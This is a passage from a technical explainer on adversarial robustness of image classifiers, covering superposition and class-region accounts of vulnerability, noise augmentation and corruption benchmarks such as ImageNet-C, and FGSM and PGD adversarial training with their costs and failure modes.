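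The mismatch also appeared in larger models. An ImageNet classifier's regions had a ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. CLIP, which matches images with text, gave a similar figure both for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

The researchers then compared 18 networks from RobustBench. In networks with higher robust accuracy, the regions tended to have a lower dimension and to be farther from a random starting image. The regions of the most robust networks still had an average dimension of about 250. In one network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the deer, dog and horse regions had ratios of 80, 133 and 140, and some of the samples looked like real animals. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the ratios ran from 1,397 to 3,016 and the samples looked like noise.

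Dimension is hard to treat as the cause of the vulnerability. The participation ratio measures spread, so it isn't strictly a dimension. Any nonempty region where the probability exceeds 0.9 has all 3,072 dimensions, even for a perfectly robust classifier, because a small enough change in any direction keeps the probability above 0.9.

Part of the correlation also comes from the sampling method. Uniform noise has almost equal variance in every direction, so its participation ratio is close to 3,072. If a tiny change is enough to make a vulnerable network confident, the samples are still nearly pure noise when the search stops. A robust network requires larger changes, which give the samples more structure. The ratio may therefore partly measure vulnerability itself. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from real images for one class and found that the distances closely tracked those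 from noise, but this result doesn't test the ratio.

Their theoretical argument is also only a rough guide. They model a region as a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid in a $D$-dimensional space and show that each missing dimension adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random point, because the squared difference between two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6. For CIFAR-10, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. The latter is a distance of about 7, or 14 times the standard L2 budget, so the model explains why regions of higher dimension are closer but not why adversarial changes are so small.

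If the account is right, augmentation should work to the extent that it shrinks these regions, and Salvatore and colleagues suggest that this is why generated images help adversarial training. An older experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues indicates that random images would not be enough. An ordinary maxout network confidently assigned 98.35% of pure Gaussian noise images to some digit. The researchers trained such a network until it no longer did this for any of them, but changing the noise by a single gradient step still fooled it.

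### More features than directions

A layer of a network with 20 units has only 20 perpendicular directions, but it may need to represent 100 features. Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, in directions that overlap. If $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction, with length 1, then reading out feature $j$ gives

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \, (v_j \cdot v_i) .$$

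A feature's readout includes interference from other features that overlap with it. On ordinary inputs most features are absent, so the interference stays small and the network can suppress it with a threshold. But an attacker can activate many features at once. If each input coordinate controls one feature and the attacker can change each coordinate by 0.05, changing the target feature's own coordinate adds 0.05 to its readout. Changing the coordinates of 30 other features that each overlap with the target by 0.1 adds another 0.15.

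Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition, the storage of more features than a network has units, makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. They used a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 units and reconstructs them. The network stores more features when each occurs less often, so they controlled superposition by varying feature frequency. Across 30 networks, errors under attack grew with superposition, except for a dip where the network stores features in opposite pairs. Training on an equal mix of clean and adversarial inputs lowered both vulnerability and the number of features stored per unit.

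Nobody can count the features in a real network directly, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to decompose a network's activations into a few active features at a time. They trained the autoencoders on ImageNet ResNet-18 models with different levels of robustness. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust models more accurately, which suggests that those models have less superposition. In the last layer, PGD examples activated an average of 351 features, compared with 126 for clean images and 128 for FGSM examples. Reconstruction error is only a proxy for superposition, and other changes in the activations might affect it. Gorton and Lewis also could not alter superposition in a real network to see whether robustness changed, so they claim only that superposition contributes to the vulnerability and is possibly its main cause.

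Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a synthetic task in which the correct class is the one with the most total evidence, so testers can recompute the right answer after every attack. The network compresses $k$ classes into $m$ dimensions. The best L2 attack is proportional to $W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$, where $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input, and $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the directions for the original and target classes. PGD found nearly the same perturbations. Their average cosine similarity with the formula ranged from 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction, compared with zero for random directions. When $m$ equalled $k$, the class directions did not have to overlap, and 1,000 attempts at each perturbation budget produced no adversarial examples.

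The arrangement of the features also determined whether attacks transferred between networks. Networks trained on independent inputs arranged their features differently each time, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated in a fixed circular pattern, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of a vision transformer and tested how well the overlap between class directions predicted an attack's effect on the other classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions but 0.16 with ten, one for each class. The two-dimensional network had only 58.7% clean accuracy, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one. Attacks still succeeded in the ten-dimensional network, where overlap between class directions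 explains little of their structure, although superposition in earlier layers might explain it. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not that it is necessary.

Noise augmentation should do little to reduce superposition, because random interference mostly cancels and a threshold can handle the rest. Adversarial training penalises the worst combination of features, which pushes a network to store fewer of them. Gorton and Lewis think this is why it lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Stevinson and colleagues warn about weight decay, a standard method that keeps weights small during training. In their CIFAR-10 networks, stronger weight decay reduced the effective dimensions of the activations from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

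### Compatible accounts and decisive experiments

The superposition explanation relies on the accumulation of small effects that Goodfellow and colleagues described, but also explains which directions are sensitive. It is also compatible with the mislabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis propose that adversarial changes activate interfering combinations of useful features, so a network trained on the altered images still learns something about real ones. Either fragile features or interference could produce large, high-dimensional class regions.

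Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects fragile features with superposition in the same kind of toy network. He made 30 of the 100 features strong, with values scaled by 6, and 70 weak, with values scaled by 0.2. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels he tested, including two at which ordinary training dropped none. But the design made this outcome likely. His attack budget was a tenth of the average input length, or about 1.3 when a fifth of the features are active, while no weak feature can exceed 0.2. Dropping the weak features also adds little to the reconstruction error. The experiment shows that the fragile-feature and superposition accounts can describe the same event, but not that real images contain fragile features of this kind.

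The explanations lead to different predictions about wider networks. If fragile patterns in the data are the cause, a wider network trained on the same images should still use them. If superposition is the cause, vulnerability should fall as the network gains dimensions, provided it doesn't fill them with new features. Testing this requires counting the features, which so far is possible only in toy networks. One could start with Stevinson and colleagues' uncompressed network, which had no adversarial examples, then make the evidence for each class noisy and add a faint cue that predicts the label. If attacks then succeeded by changing the cue, fragile features would be enough to cause vulnerability without superposition.

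Testing Salvatore and colleagues' account requires a network trained, without adversarial examples, to have lower-dimensional class regions. If AutoAttack still reduced its accuracy to zero, the dimension of the regions would be a symptom of vulnerability rather than its cause. A useful test of the linear account would compare networks with equally large gradients but different numbers of linear regions, since existing hardening methods appear to change both properties.

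## Training on noisy images

Noise augmentation means adding random noise to the training images and keeping their labels. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it as a control for their own training method and found that it hardly protected MNIST networks from FGSM at a budget of 0.25. The error rate under attack was 89.4% without noise, 86.2% after training with every pixel value randomly raised or lowered by exactly 0.25, and 90.4% after training with changes drawn uniformly from between −0.25 and 0.25.

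Their explanation is that random noise has no preferred direction. If each noise value $\eta_i$ has a mean of zero, then for any fixed direction $w$

$$\mathbb{E}[w \cdot \eta] = \sum_i w_i \, \mathbb{E}[\eta_i] = 0 .$$

Some noisy copies are easier to classify than the original. A random change of exactly 0.25 to each pixel lands on a corner of the box of permitted changes, as an FGSM change does before clipping. But a box in 784 dimensions has about $10^{236}$ corners, and a random draw practically never picks a harmful one. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as a search through the noisy copies for the few that are hard to classify.

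### The training procedure

Ford and colleagues nevertheless found clear benefits from training on Gaussian noise. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used much the same procedure:

1. Choose an upper limit for the noise strength on the 0 to 1 pixel scale, such as 0.1 for CIFAR-10 or 0.4 for ImageNet.
2. For each image, draw a standard deviation $\sigma$ evenly from between zero and that limit.
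3. Add a random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, and clip the results to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Keep the original label, compute the loss on the noisy image and update the weights as usual.
5. Draw a new $\sigma$ and new noise each time the image comes up again.

Training on noisy images lowers the average loss over the noisy copies rather than the highest loss. It adds almost no computation because generating noise requires no pass through the network. Drawing $\sigma$ from a range lets the network also train on nearly clean images. Leaving part of each batch without noise has a similar effect.

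Trainers use the same kind of noise to prepare a network for randomized smoothing, which classifies by a vote over noisy copies.

### Gains and losses on ImageNet

Ford and colleagues trained Inception v3 with a limit of 0.4 and tested it on corruptions applied in memory. They left Gaussian noise out of the average because the network had trained on it, and software problems kept them from testing motion blur, snow and frost.

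| Corruption | Ordinary training | Noise training |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 38.7% | 67.5% |
| Impulse noise | 38.0% | 66.4% |
| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% |
| Zoom blur | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Brightness | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |
| Elastic stretching | 46.8% | 51.6% |
| Pixelation | 42.8% | 51.8% |
| JPEG compression | 56.2% | 63.6% |
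| Average | 45.0% | 52.6% |

Two other kinds of noise account for about two thirds of the total gain. Accuracy on the remaining nine corruptions rose by an average of three points, and accuracy on fog and contrast fell. At the highest severity, it fell from 51.0% to 39.6% on fog and from 9.7% to 2.8% on contrast. On the released JPEG files, noise training raised average accuracy only from 38.8% to 42.7%.

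These results are compatible with the MNIST control because Goodfellow and colleagues counted errors under attack, while the table shows errors on corrupted images. Noise training also had little to correct on MNIST. An ordinary MNIST network that Ford and colleagues tested still correctly classified 96.9% of the digits at $\sigma = 0.3$, which is stronger than either kind of noise in the control. Inception v3 correctly classified only 40.3% of ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise, so its noisy training copies included many that were hard to classify.

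The effect of noise also varies from one copy to the next, even though it averages to zero. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 3,072 weights and a score of 0.5, noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ typically shifts the score by about $0.55\sigma$ in either direction. At $\sigma = 0.4$ the typical shift is 0.22, and a little over 1% of the copies are misclassified. Training on those copies pushes the decision boundary away from the image.

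But noise training does not move the decision boundary far enough to stop a strong attack. If it raises the $\sigma$ at which a network misclassifies 1% of an image's noisy copies from 0.05 to 0.25, the L2 distance to the nearest error rises from 0.12 to 0.58 under the linear formula. That would be enough to withstand the standard L2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, but an FGSM change of 0.25 on MNIST can have an L2 length of up to 7, about twelve times the 0.58 distance.

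Ford and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. Noise training raised the noise level a network could tolerate more than adversarial training did, but adversarial training moved the nearest error farther from the clean image. They described the improvement in adversarial robustness from noise training as moderate.

### Choosing the noise strength

Stronger noise lowers clean accuracy. Ford and colleagues reported these ImageNet results for networks trained and tested at several noise settings:

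| Noise setting | Clean test accuracy | Noisy test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | – |
| 0.1 | 75.5% | 73.9% |
| 0.2 | 75.2% | 70.9% |
| 0.4 | 74.2% | 65.2% |
| 0.6 | 73.3% | 59.7% |
| 0.8 | 72.4% | 54.0% |

A noise setting of $\sigma = 0.4$ lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet by less than two points. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues limited $\sigma$ to 0.1, and clean accuracy still fell from 96.3% to 93.7%. Image size probably explains much of the difference. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. Averaging 49 independent noise values divides their standard deviation by seven, so $\sigma = 0.4$ on the larger image is roughly like 0.06 on the smaller one.

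Too much noise can also undo the gain in corruption accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 corruptions other than Gaussian noise, Ford and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 76.3% for an ordinary network, 81.2% for one trained with a noise limit of 0.1, and 74.7% for one trained with a limit of 0.4. Raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.4 increased accuracy on impulse noise by another three points, to 84.5%, but accuracy on contrast changes fell from 92.2% without noise training to 58.9% at 0.1 and 41.5% at 0.4.

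Accuracy on noisy training images is a poor guide to the right setting, because a network can memorise them. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained at $\sigma = 0.15$ classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test images. The gap grows with the noise:

| σ in training and testing | Noisy training accuracy | Noisy test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
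| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% |
| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% |

The network had enough capacity to fit the noisy images, so its test errors came from failing to generalise. Ford and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, where robustness on the training images also carries over poorly to the test images.

A trainer should therefore try several noise limits and compare the resulting models' clean accuracy and corruption accuracy on held-out images. The four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supply for tuning are suitable for measuring corruption accuracy.

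### Noise types that do not carry over

Gaussian noise training helped a great deal with shot and impulse noise, but an earlier experiment had found that training on one kind of noise did not help with similar kinds. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on ImageNet photographs grouped into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. Each network trained on one kind of distortion, and on that distortion the networks outperformed people tested in a laboratory by a large margin.

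Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on one kind of noise failed on another. One network was trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. Its accuracy on images with uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, was close to the 6.25% expected from guessing. The reverse test gave a similar result, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people. Even networks trained on eight types of image at once, with one of the two noises left out, reached only 11% to 14% accuracy on the omitted noise, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on it.

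Training on many distortions therefore did not protect against an unfamiliar one, even when the training set included a closely related distortion. But the distortions in these results were very strong. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) point out in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* that Geirhos and colleagues used far higher noise levels than in their own experiments. After Gaussian training, Ford and colleagues' network improved by 28 points on impulse noise, which is closely related to salt-and-pepper noise. Whether training on one kind of noise helps a network handle another seems to depend on the strength of the noise as well as its type.

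### Why noise training hurts fog and contrast

Yin and colleagues explained the uneven gains by splitting images into spatial frequencies. A low-frequency pattern changes slowly across the image, as lighting does, and a high-frequency pattern changes from one pixel to the next, as fine grain does. Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise has the same strength at every frequency, so it hides the fine detail first. A network trained on noise learns to rely less on that detail and more on the slow variation that fog and contrast changes alter.

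Networks use fine detail that people can hardly see. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on images containing only high frequencies, and accuracy was still above 50%.

To test each network's sensitivity to different frequencies, researchers added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, each with an L2 norm of 4. The ordinary network made many errors on all but the lowest-frequency patterns. Noise training greatly reduced the errors on high-frequency patterns but made the network slightly worse on the lowest-frequency ones. On images with random noise restricted to very low frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the noise-trained one.

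On CIFAR-10-C, noise training raised accuracy on glass blur from 56.8% to 80.5% and on pixelation from 73.2% to 89.8%, but lowered it on fog from 90.0% to 71.9% and on contrast from 82.3% to 57.0%. Average accuracy rose from 77.3% to 82.9%, a clear improvement. The mean corruption error, with the ordinary network as the baseline, fell only from 100% to 98%, because noise training nearly tripled the error on fog and more than doubled it on contrast.

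Frequency is not the whole explanation, since training on low-frequency noise does not necessarily help with fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same average strength at each frequency as the fog corruption. The network became more resistant to individual low-frequency patterns, but its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than slow variation, because natural images carry most of their information in slow variation. Frequency is therefore more useful for explaining what Gaussian noise does than for designing a remedy.

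### Tuned and adversarial noise

Rusak and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had underestimated noise training because they had handled it badly. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on clean images and continued training it with noise, leaving half of every batch clean to protect clean accuracy. They also tuned $\sigma$ and found that a single fixed value worked best. Trained this way with either Gaussian noise or speckle noise (which is stronger in brighter pixels), ResNet-50 outperformed nearly every earlier method for that architecture on ImageNet-C.

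Ford and colleagues had trained a different network from scratch and added noise to every image, so the comparison does not show which change helped most. Rusak and colleagues also took their candidate values of $\sigma$ from a list inspired by the noise levels in ImageNet-C, which gives noise training some advantage on the benchmark's noise corruptions, although they report similar results on its other corruptions.

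They then replaced Gaussian noise with noise that a second network, the generator, learns to make as harmful as possible. For each batch, the generator turns random numbers into a noise pattern, scales it to a fixed L2 norm and adds it to the images. Training alternates between updating the generator to raise the classifier's loss and updating the classifier to lower it. In PGD training, the attacker designs a change for each image, whereas the generator learns one distribution and draws every pixel's noise from it independently, so it cannot exploit the details of a particular image.

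The classifier could forget how to handle earlier noise as the generator changes. Rusak and colleagues therefore kept 50% of each batch clean, added the generator's current noise to 30%, and added noise from earlier saved versions of the generator to the remaining 20%. They also periodically trained a new generator from scratch against the current classifier, a step they describe as crucial. This adversarial noise training outperformed training with their tuned Gaussian noise on ImageNet-C. Allowing the noise to be correlated within blocks of 3 by 3 pixels also improved accuracy on images corrupted with snow, which this noise resembles.

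### Noise in patches and mixtures of transformations

Adding noise to only part of an image can avoid the loss of clean accuracy. *Cutout* blanks out a square of the training image, while *Patch Gaussian* adds Gaussian noise inside a square. According to *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019), Patch Gaussian behaves more like ordinary noise training as the patch grows and more like Cutout as the noise gets stronger. The noise in the patch could have a standard deviation of up to 1.0, compared with a limit of 0.1 for noise over the whole image. For one CIFAR-10 network, the patch was 25 pixels wide in a 32-pixel image. Fine detail outside the patch stays intact, which may be why the network can still learn to use it. Rusak and colleagues note that Patch Gaussian raised ResNet-50's accuracy but did not match the best results on ImageNet-C.

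Other methods, such as AugMix, alter images in many ways. AugMix uses five geometric operations, like shifting, and four that change colour. It applies several of them in a row or blends separately altered copies of the image into one. In its full form, AugMix also adds a loss term to training that penalises the network for giving different predictions on three versions of the same image.

AutoAugment uses a mixture of image operations that an automatic search selected for clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations because the test includes both as corruptions. A network trained on the remaining operations reached 96.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 86.1% on CIFAR-10-C. Its mean corruption error was 64%, and it did worse than the ordinary network on only one corruption, pixelation. On fog it reached 94.6%, compared with 71.9% for the network trained on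 Gaussian noise.

### When the training resembles the test

Removing training operations that share a name with a test corruption may not be enough. In an experiment in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, by Eric Mintun, Alexander Kirillov and Saining Xie, none of the training operations was a blur, but networks trained on geometric operations did much better on motion-blurred images than networks trained on colour changes. Blending several shifted copies of an image produces something that looks like motion blur.

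To measure such resemblances, they take an ordinary network and record how an image operation changes the activations in its last hidden layer. If $\hat f(x)$ is the list of activations for image $x$, the effect of an operation $t$ is

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big] .$$

They then sample many operations $a$ from the training scheme and find the one whose effect is closest to the average effect of the test corruption $c$:

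$$d = \min_a \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\| .$$

This distance is small if even one sampled operation resembles the corruption. The researchers chose the minimum because a small amount of resemblance is enough to keep error low. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise in the mixture was almost zero.

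Mintun and colleagues trained a network with each of the 512 possible combinations of the nine AugMix operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between error and the distance from training scheme to corruption was above 0.6, so networks usually made fewer errors on a corruption when their training scheme resembled it more closely. Brightness was one of the exceptions. Solarising, which inverts bright areas, reduced errors on impulse noise because both put unexpectedly bright pixels in the image. Patch Gaussian was close to the benchmark's noise corruptions, so part of its success comes from that resemblance.

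A tester can check for overlap between training augmentations and test corruptions in three ways. The first is to remove augmentations that also appear in the test, as Yin and colleagues did. The second is to measure the distance between the remaining augmentations and each test corruption. The third is to add a second benchmark of dissimilar corruptions, such as CIFAR-10-C-bar or ImageNet-C-bar. Mintun and colleagues introduced these sets, each with ten new corruptions that are far from the original 15 by their measure. Like AugMix, other methods designed for robustness did much worse on these sets, though some still outperformed ordinary training.

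### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), Siedel, Regmi and colleagues used both benchmarks to compare training methods on the same CIFAR-10 network. Their noise method adds noise in patches and excludes every noise type found in either test set. Random erasing blanks out part of an image, and TrivialAugment applies a randomly chosen operation at a random strength.

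| Training | Clean | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and mirroring only | 94.61% | 71.55% | 70.5% |
| Random erasing | 95.87% | 72.86% | 78.37% |
| Random erasing and noise | 95.79% | 85.01% | 81.39% |
| AugMix | 95.82% | 86.57% | 82.5% |
| TrivialAugment | 96.83% | 87.1% | 84.28% |
| TrivialAugment, erasing and noise | 96.83% | 91.71% | 86.13% |

Each row is the best of three runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. Although the training set contained no test noise, adding noise to random erasing raised accuracy by 12 points on CIFAR-10-C, but by only three on the dissimilar corruptions. Clean accuracy barely changed. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, adding noise raised accuracy by only about one point on each benchmark.

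The best CIFAR-10 network that Siedel and colleagues trained reached 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, 88.4% on CIFAR-10-C-bar and 97.01% on clean images. They trained it for 600 epochs, or passes through the data, using TrivialAugment, erasing, noise, generated images and copies restyled to look like paintings. The previous leading method, NoisyMix, combines AugMix with image blending and noise inside the network. It reached 92.8% on CIFAR-10-C with equally long training.

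On full-sized ImageNet, AugMix's gains held up better on unfamiliar corruptions. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, report clean accuracy and mean corruption error, where lower error is better:

| Training | Clean accuracy | mCE, ImageNet-C | mCE, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 75.7% | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| AugMix | 76.2% | 72.8% | 74.8% |
| TrivialAugment | 76.7% | 70.3% | 75.5% |
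| AugMix with Suppress and Diversify | 74.9% | 68.1% | 75.4% |
| ResNet-50 with a modern recipe | 80.7% | 66.5% | 66.1% |

AugMix lowered the error by about four points on the original corruptions, ImageNet-C, and almost five on the dissimilar ones, ImageNet-C-bar. TrivialAugment helped more on ImageNet-C than on ImageNet-C-bar. Suppress and Diversify, Yang and colleagues' own method, keeps the internal filters whose outputs corruption changes least and replaces the others with rearranged copies of them. Adding it to AugMix improved the ImageNet-C result by nearly five points, but slightly worsened the ImageNet-C-bar result and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points. The modern recipe, which uses stronger augmentation and better optimisation, did better than any of these on all three measures.

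Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, tested the effect of training on the same alterations used in testing. They trained a factory inspection classifier to recognise products with missing or wrongly combined parts, then darkened some of the test photographs and shrank the objects in others. They measured AUROC, the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen faulty product a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen good one. With darkening and shrinking among the training augmentations, the system scored 94.9% on unaltered photographs and 94.1% on the altered test set. Without them, it scored 93.2% and 92.5%. Including them therefore helped about as much on unaltered photographs as on altered ones, and the alterations lowered the score by less than one point either way.

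## Training on adversarial examples

Noise training moves the nearest errors only moderately farther from each image. Adversarial training attacks the current network at every update and trains it on the altered images, so it concentrates on the changes most likely to cause errors.

### Mixing clean images and FGSM examples

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on clean images and FGSM examples together, with the loss

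$$\tilde{L}(x, y) = \alpha L(x, y) + (1 - \alpha) \, L\big(x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)), \, y\big) .$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which gives the two terms equal weight, and tried no other value because their first guess worked well enough.

On MNIST, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, this training lowered a maxout network's error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted and its error rose to 1.14%. With adversarial training, its error averaged 0.782% over five runs. They used the error on FGSM versions of the validation digits to decide when to stop training, because the error on the clean versions had become too flat to show when to stop.

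Adversarial training cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, while the noise-trained control networks stayed near 90%. The adversarially trained network also resisted transferred attacks better. It misclassified 19.6% of the examples made for the original network, which misclassified 40.9% of the examples made for the new one. But the new network's average confidence in its mistakes was still 81.4%, so a user could not reliably catch them by rejecting uncertain predictions.

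### Why this is not just a weight penalty

Under an L-infinity budget, the damage to a linear classifier is proportional to the sum of its absolute weights, $\|w\|_1$. Adversarial training might therefore seem equivalent to an L1 weight penalty, a standard technique that adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the loss. Logistic regression shows the difference. Let $m = y(w \cdot x + b)$ be the margin, which is positive when the prediction is correct. FGSM lowers the margin by exactly $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$, so the two methods minimise

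$$\ln\big(1 + e^{-(m - \varepsilon \|w\|_1)}\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \ln\big(1 + e^{-m}\big) + \lambda \|w\|_1 .$$

In logistic regression, adversarial training subtracts $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$ from the margin, inside the loss, while L1 regularization adds a penalty to the loss itself. Suppose $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$ is 2. For an image with a margin of 1, the attack raises the loss from 0.31 to 1.31. For an image with a margin of 10, it raises the loss from 0.00005 to 0.0003, which hardly affects training. The L1 penalty adds the same amount in both cases.

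Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that the L1 penalty overestimates what an attacker can do, especially with several classes, because usually no single change to the input can exploit every class's weights at once. In their MNIST experiments, a penalty coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was too strong and left the training error above 5%, although adversarial training worked well with an $\varepsilon$ a hundred times larger. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but did not improve its test error. If a model is too simple to reach large margins, however, the adversarial penalty never fades, and adversarial training makes the model fit the data even worse.

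### What training against one step leaves open

The 17.9% error rate was measured with FGSM alone, so it is only a lower bound on the error under the best attack. Training on FGSM examples lowers the loss at one point in the permitted region. A network can do this either by moving its decision boundary away from the image or by bending its loss surface so that following the gradient from the original image no longer produces an error.

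FGSM training often fails when the budget $\varepsilon$ is large. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way overfitted to the FGSM examples, did poorly on clean images and had no resistance to PGD. At smaller budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar examples, so FGSM training is reasonable.

### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues replaced the one-step attack with a general goal. They look for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss after the worst permitted change to each image:

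$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big] .$$

The inner maximisation finds the permitted change to each image that most increases the loss, and the outer minimisation trains the network on the changed images. FGSM training fits the same formula but solves the inner problem crudely, with a single gradient step. If the worst-case loss on an image is small enough, no permitted change can make the network misclassify it, whatever attack produces the change.

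Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner maximum with PGD. They justify the outer step with Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient computed at the worst-case input. A trainer can therefore find the adversarial example, hold it fixed and update the weights as if it were a normal training image. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither condition holds here. The evidence that the method works anyway comes from experiments, in which the loss on adversarial training examples fell steadily.

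### The training loop and its cost

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and seven attack steps of 2/255. One update goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training images and apply the usual random crops and mirroring.
2. Attack each image with seven steps of PGD from a random start.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images and their original labels.
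4. Update the weights, discard the altered images and draw the next batch.

One random start per image is enough, because the attack starts from a new point each time the image comes up again.

Each attack step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. An update with $N$ attack steps therefore takes about $N + 1$ times as much computation as an ordinary one, or about eight times as much for seven steps and eleven times as much for ten. The measured slowdown can be smaller. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026) reports that training with a ten-step attack took 3.6 to 5.8 times as long as training the same type of network without one, depending on the dataset. Work that the attack does not repeat, such as loading images, probably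 accounts for some of the difference.

Adversarial training also needs larger networks. The decision boundary must avoid a whole box around each image, which makes it more complicated than a boundary that only separates the images themselves. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks predicted the same class for every image, although the same networks trained successfully on ordinary images. Increasing the network's size lowered the worst-case loss.

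### Fast training with random starts

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to FGSM training, which costs only about twice as much as ordinary training, and added a random start to the attack. They also used two general methods for faster training, a learning rate that rises and then falls, and lower-precision arithmetic. They tested CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255 with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts:

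| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, no random start, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| "Free" training, 8 repeats | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
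| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

"Free" training, an earlier method by Shafahi and colleagues, uses each batch several times in a row. Each backward pass computes gradients for both the pixels and the weights, so it strengthens the attack and trains the network at the same time.

Mądry and colleagues' original CIFAR-10 training took about 80 hours, while Wong and colleagues reached 45% robust accuracy in six minutes. On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues reached 43% at a budget of 2/255 in 12 hours, compared with 50 hours for the best earlier result. In their own table, PGD training with the same speed-ups is more than four points ahead of the best one-step method. Their claim that one-step training is as effective as PGD training is true relative to Mądry and colleagues' published 45.8%.

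### Catastrophic overfitting

The two 0.00% results in the table are examples of catastrophic overfitting, in which one-step training suddenly stops providing any robustness against PGD. The collapse is visible only in accuracy under PGD, which drops to near zero within about an epoch. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal it, since the collapsed networks reach 85.18% and 86.05%, as good as or better than the one-step networks that did not collapse. Accuracy on FGSM examples doesn't reveal it either, because the network has learned to defeat that attack. Anyone using a one-step method should therefore run a short PGD attack on held-out images throughout training and keep the weights from before any collapse.

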